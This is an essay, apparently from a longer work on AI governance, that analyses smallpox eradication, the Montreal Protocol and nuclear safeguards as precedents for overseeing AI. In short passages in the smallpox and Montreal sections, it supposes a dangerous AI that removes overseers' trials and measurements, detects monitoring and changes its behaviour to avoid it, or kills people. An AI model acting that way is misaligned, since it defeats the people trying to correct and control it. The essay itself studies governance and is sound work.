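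One problem is that some vaccinations fail. The plan required at least 95% of first vaccinations to succeed. If a campaign meets its target of vaccinating 80% of people but 5% of the vaccinations fail, only 76% of the population is immune. With an R0 of 5, each case then infects 1.2 others, so the disease continues to spread slowly.

Uneven coverage is worse. Suppose teams vaccinate 90% of people in four-fifths of a country but only 40% in the remaining fifth, perhaps because it is remote or its residents move around. Average coverage is still 80%. If people mostly meet their neighbours, each case infects 0.5 others in the well-vaccinated areas but three in the poorly vaccinated fifth. Each round of infection takes about two weeks, so one case there leads to 27 new cases in the third round, about six weeks later. The National Communicable Disease Center, as the CDC was then called, investigated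 smallpox in an area of Niger that it described as well vaccinated.

In parts of India smallpox persisted even though officials had recorded more than enough vaccinations to cover 80% of the population. In 1964 a WHO expert committee concluded from this that the target should be 100%. Field studies in India had already found a better explanation: many vaccinations had failed, teams had vaccinated the same people repeatedly, and some staff had falsified their reports. The new target deepened Candau's pessimism, because he had worked in Brazil and knew that nobody could vaccinate everyone in the Amazon.

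Mass vaccination did work in many places. In 1959 smallpox was endemic (circulating continuously) in 59 countries and territories. By early 1967 it was endemic in 31, and China was among those that had eliminated it. The WHO knew little about this progress, partly because China was not a member. Mass vaccination alone would probably have been enough in South America and most of Africa too, but not in the crowded countries of South Asia or in Indonesia.

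### Ogoja

William Foege, an American doctor, headed the smallpox and measles work in eastern Nigeria. According to the epidemiologist J. M. Lane, Foege found a substantial epidemic in several communities of Ogoja Province in early 1967, before his first shipments of vaccine arrived. He could not vaccinate the whole population, so he asked friends and medical missionaries in the area for help and concentrated on the villages where people had reported smallpox.

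In *House on Fire*, Foege (2011) compares this strategy to firefighting, in which people pour water on the burning house and not on its neighbours. After his team had vaccinated only a small fraction of the population, "we were surprised to have smallpox disappear within weeks", he told PRI (2013).

The details are less certain than the story suggests. In *Smallpox eradication in west and central Africa revisited* (1998), Foege dates the first test to 1966. The Nigerian civil war did not begin until July 1967, though some popular versions have him improvising in the middle of it. Foege also warns in the preface to his book that the book probably contains errors, because he kept only rudimentary notes.

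Foege's method was not entirely new, either. PRI credits the idea to Britain in the 1890s, and Zhdanov had recommended something similar in 1958. The 1966 plan also called for a few days of intensive vaccination around newly discovered cases. But under that plan, countries with a lot of smallpox might have to complete mass vaccination before they could investigate cases in detail. The experience in Ogoja suggested that they could start with the cases.

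Other researchers were reaching the same conclusion. Between 1965 and 1968, scientists in East and West Pakistan found that cases came in clusters, even in badly affected areas, and that the disease spread more slowly than most experts believed.

From the summer of 1968, Foege and his colleagues tried to introduce the method across western and central Africa, where an American-supported campaign was already vaccinating people in 20 countries. The country figures in the official history's chapter *Western and Central Africa* add up to about 11,100 reported cases in 1967, 5,400 in 1968, 472 in 1969 and 66 in 1970. The last case occurred in May 1970. Foege, Millar and Henderson (1998), in *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa*, credit their method with stopping transmission much sooner than anyone had anticipated. The method probably helped, but these figures cannot show how much,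 because mass vaccination was going on at the same time.

### Why a few teams could stop it

The method is called surveillance and containment. A team finds a case, isolates the patient, and vaccinates the household, other contacts and most people in the immediate area. It then asks where the patient caught the disease and does the same there.

This can work even in a country with hundreds of cases, because those cases belong to only a few separate chains of infection. If about two weeks pass between one case and the next, a chain that lasts all year contains at least 25 cases. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has at most about 20 such chains, and a small number of teams can follow them.

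Smallpox suited this approach unusually well. Villagers could recognise the rash without a laboratory, and people without a rash did not pass the virus on. It spread mainly through close contact, and the 10 to 14 days between generations of cases gave a team time to contain an outbreak before it spread further. The freeze-dried vaccine withstood tropical heat, and one dose protected people for years. The virus had no animal host from which it could return, and it did not stay infectious for long outside the body under ordinary conditions.

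People with smallpox didn't spread it until they looked ill, which gave teams time to catch many new infections they would otherwise have missed. Animals didn't carry the disease, so it couldn't return from them once teams had stopped every human chain of infection. A planner could explain either fact to a health minister in a few minutes.

### How the method became policy

The Assembly adopted containment before many of the national officials who ran the campaigns did. Mass vaccination was familiar, and some managers refused to begin surveillance until they had finished vaccinating.

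| Year | Who decided or proposed | Method | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Assembly | Vaccinate 80% of people in affected countries | Vaccinations given |
| 1964 | WHO expert committee | Vaccinate everyone | Vaccinations given |
| 1966 | Assembly | Vaccinate widely, report cases and contain outbreaks | Cases, with a target of zero |
| 1970 | Assembly | Investigate and contain every reported case immediately | Cases, with a target of zero |
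| 1972 | WHO smallpox staff | Put all resources into containment and stop mass vaccination | Cases, with a target of zero |

The staff in Geneva knew that their 1972 proposal was too extreme, since mass vaccination was still useful in some places, but they thought they had to exaggerate to change people's minds. The exaggeration was so persuasive that by the 1977 emergency in Somalia, some WHO advisers considered mass vaccination heretical anywhere, whatever the need.

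The WHO could not order any country to change its method, so it had to rely on persuasion. It had called its 1967 handbook a draft so that staff would adapt it as they learned. Henderson's office also published regular case reports, so governments could compare their results with other countries'.

### India

India had the largest and most difficult national programme. It began with mass vaccination, using about 100 million doses a year from the Soviet Union, but in 1963 it still needed another 50 to 100 million doses a year. In 1968 A. R. Rao stopped transmission in the southern state of Tamil Nadu with surveillance and containment. He described his success enthusiastically to other state directors, but none followed his example.

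Each week, 8,167 health units reported to 397 district offices, which reported to 31 state offices, which reported to New Delhi. This reporting system was unreliable, partly because supervisors treated smallpox cases as evidence of poor vaccination work, so health units hid them. Officials also recorded cases under the week the illness began instead of the week of the report, which left the records in chaos.

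Health workers began searching village by village in 1972, and in 1973 they extended the searches to the whole country, which had more than half a million villages. David Sencer, who directed the CDC at the time, wrote in his foreword to Foege's book that more than 250,000 people worked on the Indian campaign. The official history gives a maximum of 150,000 at any one time for the whole world, so Sencer was probably counting everyone who took part over several years. Foege sometimes carried millions of rupees in his briefcase to make sure staff got paid.

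Searching for cases made it harder to tell whether the programme was succeeding. When Brazilian teams investigated a reported case, they found an average of 50 others, so their weekly bulletins seemed to show a growing epidemic. Overseers who knew the total but not how hard the teams were searching might have concluded that the new method was failing. But unlike a count of vaccinations, a search could show where smallpox remained, and India stopped transmission in 1975.

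### The last cases and the cost

*Smallpox eradication*, a summary of the programme written near its end, reports that the world had one small focus of infection and two known active cases in December 1976. The programme therefore came very close to meeting its ten-year target, but an epidemic in Somalia followed. The last known natural infection occurred there in 1977, according to the WHO.

Teams then spent two years searching for any missed cases. An international commission confirmed in December 1979 that the disease had disappeared from nature, and the Assembly accepted its report in May 1980. No other human disease has been eradicated.

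The Center for Global Development puts the cost of eradication between 1967 and 1979 at about $23 million a year. International donors provided $98 million and the affected countries $200 million. The total was about two-thirds more than the plan estimated, and the international share was twice the estimate, although the planners had not allowed for inflation. The plan's estimate was still far more accurate than Bush's estimate for the atomic bomb. The center also calculates that every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed in total, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it.

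### Whose achievement, and at whose expense?

Accounts of the campaign often feature a few determined Americans who overcame a hesitant bureaucracy. Bhattacharya and Campani put more weight on the intense diplomacy that followed the Soviet proposal. Bhattacharya (2013), in *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, objects that histories have concentrated on the large countries of Africa and Asia, and uses Bhutan to examine how far international agencies could influence local events. According to the official history, the number of countries with endemic smallpox had already fallen by 28 when the intensified programme began, which is also evidence against the heroic version. Foege seems to have had similar concerns. According to Sencer, he left India about six months before the end so that the recognition would go to the Indians who had done most of the work.

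Governments sometimes supported the programme for reasons unrelated to smallpox. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to improve America's image in poorer countries during the Vietnam War, according to the article in Bunk. The American campaign in Africa grew out of a plan to vaccinate children against measles. CDC staff thought that plan made little sense because poor countries could not afford to continue it, so they proposed adding smallpox vaccination to give the campaign a lasting result. The official history describes the decision as more of a by-product than a considered policy.

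The people subject to the programme had much less influence over it than the delegates did. Zhdanov had recommended compulsory vaccination from the beginning. Some patients hid from health workers to avoid being forced into hospital or to spare their families compulsory vaccination. Few patients went to clinics in areas where people burned the houses of the sick as a precaution.

Containment may have made coercion more tempting. A mass campaign that needs 80% of people to be immune can succeed despite many refusals if they are spread out, but when a team is trying to stop one of the last chains of transmission, a single contact who refuses vaccination can keep the disease spreading. The Assembly's approval of the programme shows that governments understood and accepted the plan, but it doesn't settle whether officials were justified in forcing that person to be vaccinated.

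### What the delegates could follow

The delegates understood that the aim was to end smallpox everywhere. They could also follow the plan they approved in 1959, in which each country would vaccinate enough people for the virus to run out of new hosts. Although the plan was easy to understand, it was inadequate in some of the places with the most smallpox, and nobody had good evidence for its target of vaccinating 80% of the population.

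The delegates relied on others for details, with mixed results. The 1964 expert committee misread the Indian evidence. WHO laboratories did better. They tested vaccine that 15 countries had offered in response to an appeal, and by February 1965 they had found samples from four of those countries unsatisfactory.

The 1966 plan included the method that eventually eradicated smallpox, but gave it a smaller role. Experience in Nigeria, Pakistan, India and elsewhere made it the main method. The overseers could follow this change because the aim stayed the same, the teams used a familiar vaccine, and the reason for concentrating on cases was easy to explain. They could also see the method tried in one region before they recommended it everywhere.

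Smallpox eradication is better evidence for the argument about AI than the Manhattan Project. Its many overseers debated in public and could compare the plan with its results in time to change it. Overseers of an AI plan could insist on similar conditions, including small trials and results that outsiders can measure. Yudkowsky would reply that a dangerous AI would remove these conditions. A vaccination team that missed a village could return the following month. The virus also could not detect the search and change its behaviour to avoid it, although some clinics in India hid cases from their supervisors.

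The delegates foresaw the main benefit of success, noting in their 1958 resolution that eradication might make vaccination and its expense unnecessary. But nothing in that resolution or the 1959 one suggests they considered the danger of leaving the world's people without immunity to a virus that laboratories still held. Foege's book ends with a plan for responding to a smallpox attack, and scientists have since synthesised horsepox, a related virus.

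## How did the Montreal Protocol succeed when its first plan was too weak?

The World Health Assembly changed its smallpox plan after the first one fell short. The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, included a procedure for changing its plan. The countries that signed it soon needed that procedure, because the cuts they had agreed to would have slowed the damage to the ozone layer without ending it.

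The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. When it thins, people get more skin cancer and cataracts, and crops suffer. In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and to clean circuit boards. CFCs were cheap, did not burn and rarely poisoned anyone.

### What scientists knew at the signing

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974) that CFCs could destroy ozone. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over some years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. It then gives up that atom to a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can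 destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

Scientists were much less sure how much ozone the world would lose. In 1979, the National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it estimated only 2 to 4%.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected a change in the winds or a surge in solar activity. Aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. NASA announced the first results on 30 September, two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

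Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators chose not to consider the ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it. Governments therefore approved the treaty based on a 13-year-old hypothesis and computer models of future ozone loss.

### Why halving was not enough

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries would freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They would also freeze their halon use. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years.

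A rough calculation for one gas, CFC-12, shows why halving emissions was not enough. In the mid-1980s the atmosphere held about 8 million tonnes of it. The gas lasts about a century, so sunlight destroyed around 1% of it, or 80,000 tonnes, each year. People released about 400,000 tonnes a year. Halving that would have left 200,000 tonnes a year, two and a half times what sunlight destroyed. The amount in the air would have kept growing towards 20 million tonnes, the level at which a 1% annual loss would equal emissions. Holding the amount steady at 8 million tonnes required an 80% cut.

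The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with a fuller model. It projected that chlorine would roughly triple by 2075 even if every country joined, partly because the treaty left out two common solvents.

The agreement to halve CFCs was a compromise between the United States, which wanted cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community, which at first wanted little more than a cap. The signatories did not think halving would solve the problem. The treaty's preamble gave elimination as the ultimate objective, depending on what scientists learned.

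### How the treaty works

The protocol limits totals and lets each country decide which uses to give up. To add up different gases, it gives each one an ozone-depletion potential (ODP), the ozone that a kilogram destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The treaty sets CFC-12 at 1.0 and the cleaning solvent CFC-113 at 0.8. A country that uses 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 has a total of

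1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 ODP tonnes.

The Montreal Protocol limited each country's combined use of CFCs, weighted by how much each one depletes ozone, so a country could choose which to cut. Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and enough of the solvent CFC-113 to count for another 400. After a 50% cut, it may use 700 weighted tonnes. It could keep all its solvent and reduce CFC-12 to 300 tonnes, or give up the solvent and keep 700 tonnes of CFC-12. This flexibility mattered to Japan, whose electronics industry depended on CFC-113. Halons had a separate limit, so no country could trade them against CFCs.

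The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can work this out from factory and customs records, whereas nobody could count the gas leaking from every refrigerator in the world. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 40 has consumed 70. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so if 15 of those 40 tonnes went to non-members, consumption would be 85 tonnes.

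Members also had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later stopped exporting to them. A country that stayed out therefore lost more suppliers and customers each time another joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett considers the threat of these trade restrictions central to the treaty's success, since it removed the advantage of staying outside while others paid for the cuts.

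The procedure for tightening the limits is unusual in international law. Members can "adjust" the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to agree unanimously, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide for everyone. Under the 1987 rules, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. Since 1990 it has instead had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind all members six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

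Members must review the limits at least every four years, with advice from panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. According to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026), the leaders of the scientific panel also bring any emerging problem to the members' meetings. NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, published a timetable for the 2026 assessment that allowed for two rounds of drafts, an external review and a week-long panel meeting in Geneva before the summary went to governments. These are delegated checks of the kind Groves asked for in 1942, but many more people take part and the reports are public.

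The last piece, the Multilateral Fund, came in 1990. China and India had stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should help pay for the solution. The fund covers developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and a committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries runs it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

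Members still argue about the fund's size. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed.

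### How members tightened it

In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes, and that CFCs had very probably caused the Antarctic hole. The protocol's members met in London two years later and used the adjustment procedure for the first time.

| Meeting | Main change | End of CFC production in richer countries | Projected chlorine |
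|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs and freeze halons | No date | Keeps rising |
| London, 1990 | Phase out CFCs, halons and two solvents; set up the fund | 2000 | No lasting fall |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring the dates forward; add HCFCs and methyl bromide | 1996 | Peaks, then falls |
| Kigali, 2016 | Phase down HFCs | Already past | Unaffected |

The chlorine column is based on *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, the scientific panel's guide for general readers. According to the guide, chlorine was first projected to decline under the Copenhagen changes, five years after the signing. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs.

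HCFCs were the first substitutes for many uses. They still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, so members accepted them as a stopgap and later set dates for phasing them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they don't deplete the ozone layer. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use grew quickly because the treaty had created a market for them.

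The Kigali Amendment commits countries that ratify it to cut HFC use by about 80% by 2047. In a recent bulletin, WMO counted 164 ratifications and estimated that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all members have met their first targets.

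### Why did industry come round?

Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. American producers and users had also formed a lobby to resist controls. In September 1986, both DuPont and the lobby said they would support international limits. In March 1988, days after the scientists' report on the northern latitudes, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

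Benedick attributes the agreement mainly to diplomacy. American negotiators, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and scientists persuaded governments to act before they had proof and before good substitutes existed for many uses. The treaty then gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. DuPont's own statements support this. The company said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment.

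Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on what happened after the signing. The technology panels brought together engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who had reason to attend because their employers needed to replace the chemicals anyway. They swapped solutions and reported to governments that deeper cuts were feasible. Governments then set stricter limits, which gave the engineers more problems to solve. The Canadian company Northern Telecom, for example, found ways to make circuit boards that didn't need cleaning with CFCs, and reported that it saved more than it spent.

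Economists tend to stress that the cuts were a bargain. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, an AI governance course reading from AI Safety Fundamentals, includes part of a 2007 essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that the United States backed the treaty because a domestic cost-benefit analysis favoured it. The EPA estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Sunstein concludes that compliance would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had complied, since the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

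A less flattering account holds that DuPont wanted a ban because it expected to sell patented replacements at higher prices, and that American firms facing a lawsuit and possible regulation at home wanted foreign rivals to be bound by the same rules. This is probably partly true, but it cannot explain why DuPont neglected the replacements for most of the 1980s. The replacements also won less of the market than their makers might have hoped, because users met much of the demand by switching to soapy water or hydrocarbon propellants, or by reducing leaks.

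The cost-benefit figures explain why the United States wanted a treaty in 1987, but they explain little about why the limits went from a halving to a ban within three years. Parson's account of the panels explains that better. His account also fits the economists' emphasis on cheap substitutes, though nobody in 1987 knew how cheap many of them would turn out to be.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

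By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, so its concentration in the air should have fallen at a steady or gradually increasing rate. In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that it fell only about half as fast after 2012. They calculated emissions from the measured concentrations and the rough rate at which the atmosphere destroys the gas, and found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and other evidence suggested eastern Asia.

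Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but it was unlikely to start leaking faster everywhere at once, so someone was probably making the gas again. Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam factories, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, traced the source more closely. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from particular directions. The researchers ran weather models backwards and located most of the extra Chinese emissions in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. These emissions accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and nobody has firmly located the rest.

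China inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers. Two further studies showed in 2021 that global emissions had dropped by 2019 to about their level before 2013. Continued illegal production could have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by years.

The treaty's own records missed all of this because they contain only what governments report. Independent scientists detected it after about five years, and they could locate it only because two stations happened to be downwind. Members have been slow to act on that weakness. Today, measurements in the air also show higher emissions of HFC-23 than countries report. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members at the November 2026 meeting encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on how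 to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

### The ozone layer today

Members have phased out 99.5% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these substances have declined in the Antarctic stratosphere by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

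The executive summary of the next assessment is available, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Other recent estimates put full recovery somewhat later than the 2022 ones did. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks (raw materials), which the treaty exempts, could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

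One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO's bulletin (2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles at its greatest extent, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

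### How much the signatories understood

The aim and the basic plan were easy to understand, since fewer CFCs would mean less chlorine and therefore more ozone. The signatories could also learn from the models that the first cuts would be too small. They approved them anyway because they could not agree on larger ones and expected to revisit the issue.

Much of what governments understood and approved in 1987 was a method for deciding what to do next. The 1959 smallpox resolution was also a plan that overseers could understand, but of a different kind, because its supporters thought vaccinating 80% of people would be enough. The treaty resembles the Manhattan Project in relying on a method for choosing the next steps, but its members could read the evidence for each revision and argue about it in public.

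The delegates left the technical details to the panels, which had a good record. The delegates could not have checked whether a new solvent would clean a circuit board, but the panels included people who had tried it.

The protocol's effects on the climate were mixed. Cutting CFCs slowed global warming considerably, because they are strong greenhouse gases. But members did not agree to limit the HFCs that replaced many of them until 2016, although scientists had known much earlier that HFCs also warm the planet. The warming from HFCs built up slowly enough that limiting them was still worthwhile.

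### What writers on AI take from it

The proposal for a multinational AGI consortium uses the protocol as a precedent, but the comparison is weakest on the switch to a safer technology. A factory that cleaned circuit boards didn't need the chlorine in its solvent, so it lost nothing when it found a cleaner without any. Customers for advanced AI want the general ability that makes it dangerous, and no safe system can yet do the same work.

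*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a system that resembles a different part of the protocol, its ban on trade with non-members. An international body would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets a common standard, and members would refuse goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. Barrett's analysis is a reason to take the proposal seriously. It would be harder to enforce than the protocol's ban, since a customs officer can test a cylinder for CFCs but cannot easily tell whether an AI system helped design a car.

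Sunstein points out that the United States gained from cutting CFCs whatever anyone else did, so Montreal was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by cheating while the others comply. That kind of unilateral gain may be harder to find with AI, which his essay does not mention in the part that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints. A government that expects a decisive advantage from building advanced AI while its rivals hold back is in a prisoner's dilemma, or believes it is. If it became convinced that the AI would probably kill its own citizens too, its position would be much closer to the American one in 1987, but convincing it would be the difficult part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem, and that competition pushes developers to release systems before testing them properly.

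The same course reading lists subtle, theory-dependent accident risks among the ways AI differs from nuclear technology. The risks of CFCs were also subtle and dependent on theory for more than a decade, and governments signed anyway, which is encouraging for people who want an AI treaty before a disaster. The reading also includes an excerpt from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which finds that complete bans on weapons have generally lasted better than complicated rules about their use. The protocol is a partial exception, because it began with percentages and weighted totals and became a ban later. Enemies at war need a line that both can see without talking, whereas the protocol's members had years of meetings and shared records.

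Chlorine built up gradually, so a treaty that was too weak in 1987 could still be strong enough by 1992. Yudkowsky would dispute that an AI treaty would have those years. An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, so that members could lower a limit on computing power within six months instead of waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. But some people expect dangerous systems to arrive within a few years and to leave no second chance. If they are right, even six months might be too slow.

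## How does the nuclear nonproliferation regime work, and how well?

The governments behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) wanted nuclear power to spread without nuclear weapons spreading too. That was a harder problem than the one facing the members of the Montreal Protocol, who set out to get rid of chemicals they could replace. The NPT project also has no end point. If it works, countries continue not to build bombs, and nobody can be sure which of them would otherwise have built one.

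### Who wanted a treaty

Ireland began asking the United Nations for an agreement in 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text. The Soviet government mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. American officials feared that China's first test, in October 1964, would push India and Japan into building weapons of their own. In August 1967 the two superpowers gave identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

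The countries without nuclear weapons won firmer language on peaceful nuclear energy, a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament, and regular conferences to review progress. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It opened for signature on 1 July and took effect in March 1970.

Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty expected different things from it. The superpowers hoped to hold the number of nuclear powers at five, which suited them both. Many other governments saw the freeze as temporary and expected disarmament to follow. West Germany and Italy, which worried about their nuclear industries, opposed a permanent commitment, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, without a vote.

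### The terms

The treaty's members give their reasoning in one clause of the preamble, where they declare that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The treaty's other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire them.

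Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards. These are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Members may export nuclear material and equipment to those countries only under safeguards.

Two articles set out what countries get for giving up the bomb. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In Article VI all members undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. (There was a third inducement. Article V offered cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Nobody ever took it up.)

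Article X lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This leaves a gap, because Article IV lets a member build plants that bring it close to a weapon, under inspection, and the member can then withdraw.

Article III did not settle which exports needed safeguards. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 15 members when it published the rules in 1978 and has 48 now. The group keeps a list of reactors, enrichment equipment and similar items that members export only under safeguards. In 1992 it added a second list, for dual-use goods such as certain machine tools, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. That year its members also agreed to supply major nuclear items only to countries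 that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and its rules are only as strong as each member government's own licensing law. Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network sold centrifuge technology despite these rules. In 2008, at American urging, the members exempted India from the full-safeguards requirement, although India had never joined the NPT. The exemption made the benefits of joining the treaty look smaller.

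### How inspectors decide that something is missing

Safeguards consist mostly of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter, how quickly it must detect a loss, and the smallest loss its measurements can detect.

The IAEA judges how much nuclear material matters by the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against the common mistake of treating it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

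How soon inspectors must notice a loss of nuclear material depends on its conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
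| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These conversion times rest on the cautious assumption that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a loss within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A month is longer than the conversion time for the most dangerous materials, and even prompt detection might leave diplomats only days to respond.

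The material balance determines how large a loss inspectors can find. To calculate it, they take the amount of material a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what they measure at the end. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for."

Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 60 kg, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg, so it should have 80 kg left. Inspectors measure 74 kg:

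60 + 1,000 − 980 − 74 = 6 kg unaccounted for.

The 6 kg may not be missing. Scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate, and some plutonium sticks to the equipment. Suppose these errors together give the balance a standard deviation of 5 kg, or 0.5% of what the plant receives in a year. If nothing is missing, the balance will usually fall within a few kilograms of zero.

The inspectors must therefore choose a threshold for raising the alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of cases, the normal curve puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.2 kg, so 6 kg does not trigger it. A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards. To push the balance over the threshold 95% of the time, the loss must exceed 8.2 kg by another 1.645 standard deviations:

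(1.645 + 1.645) × 5 kg = 16.5 kg.

That is about two significant quantities. A loss of exactly 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about 48% of the time. The plant would need to cut its standard deviation to 2.4 kg to detect that loss 95% of the time.

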